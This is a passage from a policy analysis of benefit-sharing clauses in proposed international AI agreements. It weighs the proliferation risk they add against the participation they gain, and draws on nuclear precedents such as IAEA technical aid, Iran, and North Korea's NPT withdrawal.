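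A treaty right to service would not transfer any technology. The treaty could list the only grounds for suspension, require notice and send disputes to an independent panel. The supplier's government would have to make its companies comply, since private providers can refuse customers. After Eurodif, few recipients would accept compensation twelve years later, so the service would need to continue while the panel decided. But continued service would also protect a government that was using it to build a weapon. The treaty could reduce this danger by guaranteeing only low-risk services, such as translation and reading X-rays, during a dispute and letting the provider suspend research agents immediately. A government that mainly worried about its hospitals losing service might accept those terms, but one that wanted its own AI industry or a weapons option probably would not.

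## How much risk a clause adds to diffusion already under way

Many governments will obtain capable AI whether or not an agreement gives it to them. Companies publish strong models for anyone to download, and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. A clause that gives a state something it would soon have had anyway adds little risk. But if the rest of the agreement stops AI from spreading, the same clause can add a lot of risk, because the recipient would otherwise have waited years.

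### A formula for marginal risk

The risk a clause adds depends on how dangerous each recipient would be with the shared capability, how much sooner the clause supplies it, and how much danger the agreement prevents by attracting members. A simple formula can combine these factors, but only as an illustration, because nobody has reliable numbers to put into it.

Marginal risk = (r₁ × t₁) + (r₂ × t₂) + … − A

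Each r is the expected number of extra disasters per year from one recipient having the capability. If a recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using a shared model for a mass-casualty attack that its existing models could not have supported, or of letting someone steal the model for such an attack, its r is 0.001. Each t is how many years earlier the recipient gets the capability because of the clause. If it would have had the capability in 2030 and the clause supplies it in 2028, t is 2. A is the risk avoided because states that would have stayed out without the clause join and accept the agreement's limits.

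The formula treats r as constant, although defences may improve and users may become more skilled. It also treats recipients as independent, although a leak from one could give the capability to everyone. Despite these faults, it separates how dangerous a capability is from how much the clause changes who has it, two questions that are easy to confuse.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

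For model weights, t is currently short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available hosted model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading releases since 2024 had trailed by two to six months, so the lag has been fairly stable.

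On a different index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be a better guide to ordinary use. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual lag at 6 to 18 months. The most relevant measure for a clause is the lag in a particular dangerous ability, which UK AISI put at four to seven months for hacking.

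All these estimates measure the lag from a hosted model's public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A clause that offered a developer's unreleased models would therefore bring capability forward by more than the published lags suggest.

Even a few months' head start can matter. Moonshot's score on its own hacking test more than doubled between Kimi K3 and the next release, about three months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser, based on security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders who have a better model than attackers for three months can use it to find and repair flaws first. A clause that gave everyone the model on the same day would remove that head start.

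The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish model weights. If Chinese developers stopped, the best remaining open-weight model would be Ergo, and the lag on Raschka's measure would almost double, to six months.

### Falling training costs

A state can also catch up by training its own model. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute this takes, a figure from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

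Ho has since replaced that estimate with a much higher one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is that compute needs fall tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The new figure includes the later stages of training, which earlier estimates did not fully capture. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level, which is close to what a follower would want to know.

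This uncertainty matters greatly for an agreement. If a model takes 10^25 operations to train today, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 50 years to train it. Three years from now, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six years if compute needs fell twofold a year, in 18 days if they fell tenfold, and in less than four hours if they fell 50-fold. Kembery (2024) warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small, cheap models would weaken controls based on compute, and cited a projection that the cost of training to a given level would fall 1,000-fold in five years. At Ho's best guess, compute needs would fall 1,000-fold in three years.

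A small country may benefit more slowly than average, however. Ho attributes much of the progress to better training data, some of which stronger models generate, so a follower may need access to those models. Some improvements also help most in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such improvements could account for most of the gains from 2017 to 2023. In one of its comparisons, the transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated a long way to reach the size of real models. But if the pattern holds, a state with few chips will catch up more slowly than the headline rates imply.

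The price of using AI is falling too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites yearly declines of ninefold to 900-fold in the price of a fixed capability. If a clause halved the price of hosted access, a country could afford that capability about four months sooner at the slower rate and a little over one month sooner at the faster rate. Such a subsidy may do a lot of good in those months, but it makes little lasting difference to who can use a model.

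### The limits on Chinese chip supply

Chips spread much more slowly than weights. China has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, but American export controls restrict the chips it can buy and the machines it needs to make better chips.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

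The shortage extends well beyond one site. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million, and that its main chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 25 times as much compute. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much suitable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

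China can still train strong models. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, a site with Horinger's capacity could do that many in about two days. The shortage mainly limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run, how many users they can serve and how large their biggest models can be.

A clause that shared chips could therefore bring capability forward by years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, which implies a t of two or three years.

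If Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, the sale would bring Chinese capacity forward by closer to one year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put their rented capacity at about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100, so three million H200s would provide only slightly more compute than that forecast. But the forecast dates from October, before the American rule that restricts such rentals. If the rule works, China will have fewer other ways to get compute, and any chips that a clause provides will add more risk.

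### Three months or ten years

Suppose a clause gives 20 governments the weights of a leading hosted model, each with an r of 0.001. If similar weights would become public three months later, the clause adds 20 × 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.005 expected disasters. Only those three months count, because after that the governments would have had equivalent weights anyway.

If the agreement halts frontier development, stops companies from publishing better models and keeps others from catching up for ten years, the same clause adds 20 × 0.001 × 10, or 0.2 expected disasters. That is forty times as much, although the model, the recipients and the yearly risk are the same.

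| What the agreement does | Time by which the clause brings the model forward | Expected disasters added |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves diffusion alone | 3 months | 0.005 |
| Delays diffusion for a while | 2 years | 0.04 |
| Halts progress and blocks diffusion | 10 years | 0.2 |

In the last case, the clause may also become the main source of risk from diffusion. If smuggling, theft and secret projects together added 0.05 expected disasters over the ten years, the clause would account for four-fifths of the total. Sharing weights is especially troublesome because a supplier that realised its mistake in the first year could not take them back.

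Keeping r the same in every row may exaggerate the danger of sharing under a halt. Governments would still have the open-weight models that were public before the halt began. If those were only three months behind the shared model, the recipients would gain three months of progress and keep that advantage for ten years. This might matter very little, but it would matter a great deal if the shared model could guide a novice through making a virus and the public ones could not. A clause limited to models no more capable than the public ones would avoid the problem, since it would not give recipients any capability sooner.

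Ten years is also an optimistic estimate of how long a halt would last. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. The middle row of the table is therefore probably a better guide to a partly enforced agreement.

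*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what would weaken a stricter halt. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments would need to restrict AI research for the halt to last more than a few months. The arithmetic supports him. If compute needs fell tenfold each year, they would fall by a factor of ten billion over ten years, and no limit on chips could remain effective. States might also stockpile chips before the rules took effect or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Developers might learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the limit.

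Barnett considers preventing the training of a dangerous model much easier than containing one that exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. A clause that shared chips or training methods could shorten the halt and so bring dangerous capability sooner to every state, not only the recipients. The formula leaves this out, so it probably understates the risk of sharing those goods under a strict agreement.

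How much risk a clause adds also depends on what it is compared with. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could impose new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax them in return for concessions. Relaxing the controls would add risk compared with the same agreement without a clause, but it might add none compared with having no agreement, since the recipients would only get back what they could previously have bought. A negotiator deciding whether to include a clause needs the first comparison, while a government deciding whether to support the whole agreement needs the second.

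### Whether many states could have built centrifuges unaided

The nuclear version of this question is how soon recipients of aid could have developed the technology without it. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, argued in the journal *International Security* in 2014 that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-style gas centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could readily control. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on declassified American government studies. He also thought a hidden centrifuge plant would be extremely difficult to detect, and concluded that governments should do more to reduce demand for nuclear weapons.

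If Kemp is right, denying technology delays its spread less than suppliers hope, and sharing it does less harm. But the delay can still be substantial. Iran needed more than a decade even with the Khan network's help. Kroenig's finding that help with enrichment greatly raised the chance of a bomb also suggests that outside help mattered to states that might eventually have succeeded alone.

Kemp's argument applies better to AI model weights than to chips. A government can download a strong model without building anything, so the case against relying on denial is even stronger for weights than it was for centrifuges. The argument fits chips poorly because Kemp's basic centrifuge needs no scarce imports, while the best AI chips come from a handful of factories, and even China expects to trail for years.

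Kemp's emphasis on demand also supports giving states a reason to cooperate. If governments can eventually obtain a technology whatever suppliers do, their willingness to accept limits matters more than exactly when they get it.

### The participation argument

The best-known proposal to use benefits in this way is "Chips for Peace", which the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use joint measures, such as export controls on chips and cloud computing, to prevent non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls would put states that stayed out at a disadvantage.

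This is the argument for a large A in the formula. A state outside the agreement can train models without outside checks, sell them to anyone, or host companies that want to avoid the rules. If benefits persuade it to join and comply, the agreement removes some of that danger. In the three-month case above, the clause adds 0.005 expected disasters. Bringing in a single state whose compliance cut the yearly risk by 0.0005 for ten years would offset that. In the ten-year case, offsetting the added risk would take forty such states, or one whose compliance cut the yearly risk by 0.02.

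Those larger savings are possible because participation also matters more under a halt. Barnett thinks pressure might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to comply, but that enough untracked chips in those states could make the scheme unworkable. Suppose a state would otherwise have broken the halt after two years. A clause that persuaded it to join could keep dangerous systems from everyone else for another eight years.

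The clause's effect on risk depends on which states it attracts. A country with no chips or AI companies reduces risk very little by accepting limits on them, although its membership may help to prevent smuggling. In nuclear agreements, the United Arab Emirates renounced uranium enrichment when it had no enrichment program, while Iran refused to. An AI clause could likewise attract mostly states that would not have posed much risk anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states through the two countries' influence and, if necessary, sanctions. If so, few members would join because of the clause, and A would be small.

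Sharing can also change how much a state invests in its own AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a recipient might do better by accepting a share of the benefits than by entering an expensive race it would probably lose. But they also cite models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap and encourages a lagging state to race. Money and finished medicines should encourage racing less than chips or training methods do, because they do less to improve the state's chances of winning.

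### States that take the benefits and cheat

The participation argument assumes that members comply. Dennis and colleagues observe that all states may gain from common standards, but that each has a reason to ignore them. A government could join, collect the chips or weights, and use them to continue a secret programme. It would add to the risk without contributing to A. Membership might even help that government, since other members would be more willing to sell it equipment. If Miller is right that civilian programmes attract scrutiny, membership could also expose cheating, but only if inspectors can see the relevant work.

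Suppose that, under a ten-year halt, an honest member adds 0.01 expected disasters by having the shared model and removes 0.03 by accepting the limits, for a net reduction of 0.02. A cheat removes nothing and is more likely to misuse the model, so suppose it adds 0.05. The clause then reduces risk only if fewer than about 29% of the states it brings in are cheats. If cheats were no more dangerous with the model than honest members, that limit would rise to about 67%. The difference matters because a state that wants a weapon has more reason than others to join for the technology.

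Enforcement could improve these odds by detecting cheats sooner or deterring them, and a supplier can also improve them by offering something less useful to a cheat. If a monitored service carried a tenth of the risk of the weights for honest and cheating members alike, the clause would reduce risk unless more than about 85% of the new members cheated. This assumes the same states would join in return for the service, but governments that want their own AI might well refuse it.

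## Conditions a clause can attach and what survives a breach or exit

A supplier can make cheating less rewarding by attaching conditions to what it shares. Nuclear suppliers added many such conditions after India's 1974 test. Since then, conditions have controlled future deliveries much better than they have recovered past ones, so an AI clause should exclude anything the supplier could not accept losing control of.

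### How nuclear suppliers tightened their terms

Canada's agreement with India limited the CIRUS reactor to peaceful purposes, and India said its nuclear explosion was peaceful. Later agreements closed this gap by banning all nuclear explosives as well as military uses. Since 1978, American law has also required new partners without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, including those that involve no American technology. Such a partner needs American consent to enrich, reprocess or pass on the material it receives. If it tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA inspection agreement, the United States may demand the material and equipment back.

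A right of return is of little use if the supplier has lost track of what it supplied. The American Security Project's *GAO*, a summary of auditors' testimony to Congress, reports that US agencies could not fully account for American nuclear material abroad. In 1993 officials could confirm the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg of highly enriched uranium.

Suppliers also had to stop buyers from playing them off against one another. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2011 they added specific criteria, such as full compliance with inspections. Governments announce that they will follow the guidelines in letters rather than by signing a treaty. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands*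 (2011) circulated one such letter. Members can also make exceptions, as they did in 2008 for India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

The IAEA tightened the terms of its technical aid in 1977. Its *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) lists four sensitive areas: enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and the handling of plutonium. The rules do not forbid aid in these areas, although Brown and Kaplow describe the decision as a refusal to provide it. They require inspections if a project makes a "substantial contribution" in one of the four areas, and the agency judges what is substantial. Training courses are exempt, and fellowships normally are too. The list omits uranium mining, although Brown and Kaplow's examples of risky aid include uranium projects.

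### How reviewers missed risky projects

The United States pays about a quarter of the cost of the IAEA's aid programme, and US experts tried to check projects in advance. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that from 1998 to 2006 the Energy Department and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals for proliferation risk but saw only the titles of 97% of them. The reviewers raised possible concerns about 43 proposals, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of those. The State Department could document its response in only one case.

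A project's title can hide its purpose. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reactor, a heavy-water design at Arak, could have made plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's staff approved the request, even though the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations the year before. The board rejected the request after the United States and others objected.

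The IAEA's own inspectors were better placed to spot such projects, but until 2005 they reviewed projects only after the fact, according to Brown and Kaplow. GAO dates the start of their proposal reviews to 2004 and reports that the IAEA kept the results secret, including how many proposals had raised concerns. Outsiders therefore could not tell how well the reviews worked.

These failures do not prove that any project helped a state build a bomb. Many projects concerned crops, insect pests or medicine, and the State Department argued that nobody had shown that aid to Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria had contributed to a weapons programme. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be confident of this. The IAEA awarded about 1,600 fellowships a year but did not systematically check whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work.

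Some of this improved after the audit. Aloise told Congress in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) that the IAEA was sharing proposals earlier and that the State Department was keeping better track of the worrying ones.

### An agency that both promotes and polices

Part of the problem is that the IAEA has to promote nuclear technology as well as police it. Staff who run an aid programme succeed by delivering projects, and every refusal may offend a member state. The official in charge of the IAEA's programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. Officials said only the member states could decide to restrict aid. In 2007, about 46% of the aid went to states and territories without an Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

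Three of the agency's projects supported the Bushehr reactor in Iran. The State Department concluded that responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have refused to sell Iran the same technology directly.

However, an agency that only carried out inspections might have attracted fewer members. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, describes access to technology as a necessary exchange for control over its use. Developing states had seen inspections as an attempt by the great powers to keep the technology's benefits from them. But Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, argues that it was still unclear which of the agency's goals should come first.

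### Iran's partial loss of aid

According to Davenport, the states that negotiated the NPT's inspection system expected the threat of losing technical aid to help deter cheating. The IAEA was slow to carry out that threat against Iran. Its board found Iran in breach in September 2005, but the agency did not restrict aid until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had ordered it to. The penalty was also small, since Iran had received an average of only $1.4 million a year since 1997 and its enrichment programme did not depend on the money.

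The suspension was targeted. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) sorts 55 projects that involved Iran or were open to it. Staff recommended that 33 continue, 10 stop and 12 go ahead only for activities that staff had checked individually. Iran kept help with cancer drugs, foot-and-mouth disease and the safety of Bushehr, but lost help with planning future power plants and setting up a nuclear technology centre.

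A supplier can therefore stop risky aid without cutting off hospitals if each project has a narrow purpose. The projects that needed individual checks were mostly broad ones, such as training that covered both medicine and nuclear power. The same problem is worse with a general-purpose AI model, because one account can serve almost any purpose. Separate accounts for hospitals, universities and ministries would make partial suspension easier.

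### What North Korea kept when it left

Under Article X of the NPT, a state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it left in January 2003, it said it had to wait only the one day remaining from its 1993 notice.

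Between those dates, in 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which an international consortium would build. The consortium would not deliver the key nuclear parts until North Korea had fully complied with its inspection agreement. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty without receiving the key parts. Staged delivery protected the suppliers but did not keep North Korea in the agreement.

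North Korea kept a Soviet research reactor, Soviet-trained scientists, and a plutonium-producing reactor it had built itself. It also had about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which it reprocessed for plutonium. The oil was gone, and when the consortium's last workers left in 2006, North Korea would not let them take their construction machinery. It tested a bomb that October. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme after that test, more than three and a half years after North Korea's withdrawal.

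North Korea built the crucial reactor itself, so its case is weak evidence that peaceful aid gave it the bomb. It is much better evidence of what remains after a country leaves an agreement. When North Korea left the NPT, inspections ended almost at once, but it kept the equipment, material and skills. Roberts warned in 2012 that Iran could also leave the treaty without penalty.

### What an AI supplier could recover

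An AI supplier would face the same problem to different degrees, depending on what it had shared.

| What the supplier shared | What it can stop | What it can take back | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments | Unspent funds that it can freeze | Whatever it has bought |
| Finished products | Further deliveries | Very little | Its stocks, and any product it can copy |
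| Hosted access | The whole service, within minutes | Nothing, because the model never left | Answers, working code and any model trained on the outputs |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Repairs, replacements and any built-in licences | The chips, if the recipient cooperates | Machines that may work for years |
| Model weights | Updates and newer models | Nothing it can verify | The full model |
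| Trained people | Further courses and visits | Nothing | Their skills and contacts |

A right to demand return would matter mainly for chips, since inspectors can count them and a state cannot copy them. Even then, a government that refused to return them would keep them unless other states could pressure it into giving them up.

The threat of suspension is also weaker when the recipient keeps something that can replace much of the service. Suppose a hosted service is worth $200 million a year to a state. If the state has weights that provide four-fifths of that value, losing the service costs it only $40 million a year. A supplier that shares weights therefore loses most of its influence over the recipient as well as control of the model.

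### Terms for an AI clause

Existing AI proposals differ on whether benefit sharing should have conditions. Miotti's draft would require parties to report suspected violations, but its article on sharing benefits does not suspend those benefits for a party that breaks the rules. Adan and colleagues' framework, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in December 2025, includes limits. Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities is one of its three pillars, and it defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety".

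Treating non-proliferation as part of benefit sharing is a sensible starting point, because recipients would also suffer if a dangerous system spread. But non-proliferation can conflict with technology transfer, another pillar of benefit sharing, so a clause needs rules for which takes priority.

The simplest rule is a list of items that nobody may share, which might include the weights of unreleased frontier models, unpublished training methods and chipmaking equipment. Nuclear suppliers have long used lists of sensitive technology, though usually to require restraint or inspections rather than to ban sharing outright. The gaps in the IAEA's four areas suggest that an AI list should cover any model that fails an agreed danger test, not only the systems its drafters can name. The list would also need frequent updates, so a technical panel could be allowed to add items quickly. Removing an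 item could require a vote of the parties, which would make exceptions like India's harder to obtain.

For everything else, access could grow as a state builds a record of compliance. The 1994 deal with North Korea is a partial precedent. An AI supplier might provide money and medicines from the start, filtered chat once inspections had begun, and cloud computing after two years without a serious breach. A state that intended to cheat could comply until it reached the highest level of access, so even that level should include only what the supplier could bear to lose.

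Judging countries by their compliance records can also be unfair to poorer ones. Roberts points out that states with less developed bureaucracies may send the IAEA incomplete reports through inexperience rather than deceit. An AI clause could pay for help with record-keeping and treat a refusal to admit inspectors much more seriously than an incomplete report.

A body other than the one that promotes sharing should approve each transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency oversee the partnership that develops a shared model, the transfer of that model and the sites that run it. The reviewers would need a full technical description and the power to refuse a transfer before delivery. They could publish how many proposals they had refused without revealing their details. No such agency exists for AI yet, and the IAEA's history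 suggests that an AI agency would struggle if its budget or popularity depended on approving transfers.

Suspension should be automatic for clearly defined breaches, so that a violator's allies cannot delay it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a formal complaint would bring back earlier UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. But even automatic penalties depend on governments to apply them. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which limited their effect.

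For some AI services, 30 days would also be too long. The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on how quickly a state could turn material into a bomb, which Roberts gives as 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium and about a year for low-enriched uranium. A clause could set its deadlines the same way. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about three days, so a refusal to admit inspectors there should cut off access within hours.

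Some duties should continue after a state leaves. American nuclear agreements already require this, but a state that has left may dispute which duties still apply. After the agreement covering India's Tarapur power station expired in 1993, the United States maintained that India still needed American consent to reprocess the spent fuel. India disagreed but accepted continued inspections at the station. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state leaving the NPT remains responsible for earlier violations. It also encouraged, but did not require, suppliers to insist on a right to demand the return of what they had supplied.

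An AI clause could keep supplied chips under inspection until their owner returns or destroys them. It could also end access to cloud computing and research agents as soon as a state gives notice of withdrawal, so that the state could not use the notice period to train a model or collect outputs for distillation. A ban on military use could continue after a state leaves. The supplier would have some means of enforcing the ban for chips, through built-in licences or a deposit the state would forfeit, but little means of enforcing it for weights and skills. Nobody has tested these terms in an AI treaty.

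### The recipients' objection

Most of these terms make the benefit easier to withdraw, which many recipients fear. Bioni and colleagues call access to AI "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can restrict it. They propose binding access rights and continuity clauses. Without such protections, a state that accepts permanent limits on its own AI in return for a service may lose the service at any time and still be bound by the limits.

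Proposals divide along the same lines, depending on whether they are written with suppliers or recipients in mind. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers why the US government might share benefits, discusses money and monitored access to private models, both of which a supplier can stop. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding limits on extreme risks will not attract broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. Its examples are help with adapting open models, shared regional computing and treating open models as public goods. A supplier could not easily withdraw these, which would reassure recipients but leave the supplier with little means of punishing a recipient that cheats.

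Automatic rules can partly address the objection if the treaty allows suspension on no other grounds. But penalties would still be unequal, because a recipient that broke the rules would lose its service, while a supplier that broke them might lose nothing. Suppliers could pay a deposit in advance, which an independent panel would award to a recipient after a wrongful suspension. This would make a politically motivated suspension more expensive, though the money would not replace a working hospital system.

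If the terms still look too one-sided, states with enough money and engineers may build their own systems. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could develop competitive models by pooling their computing power, talent and data. Pakistan reacted similarly in 1976, when it refused stricter nuclear terms from Canada. Canada then stopped supplying Pakistan's only power reactor. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves, and the country continued its weapons programme.
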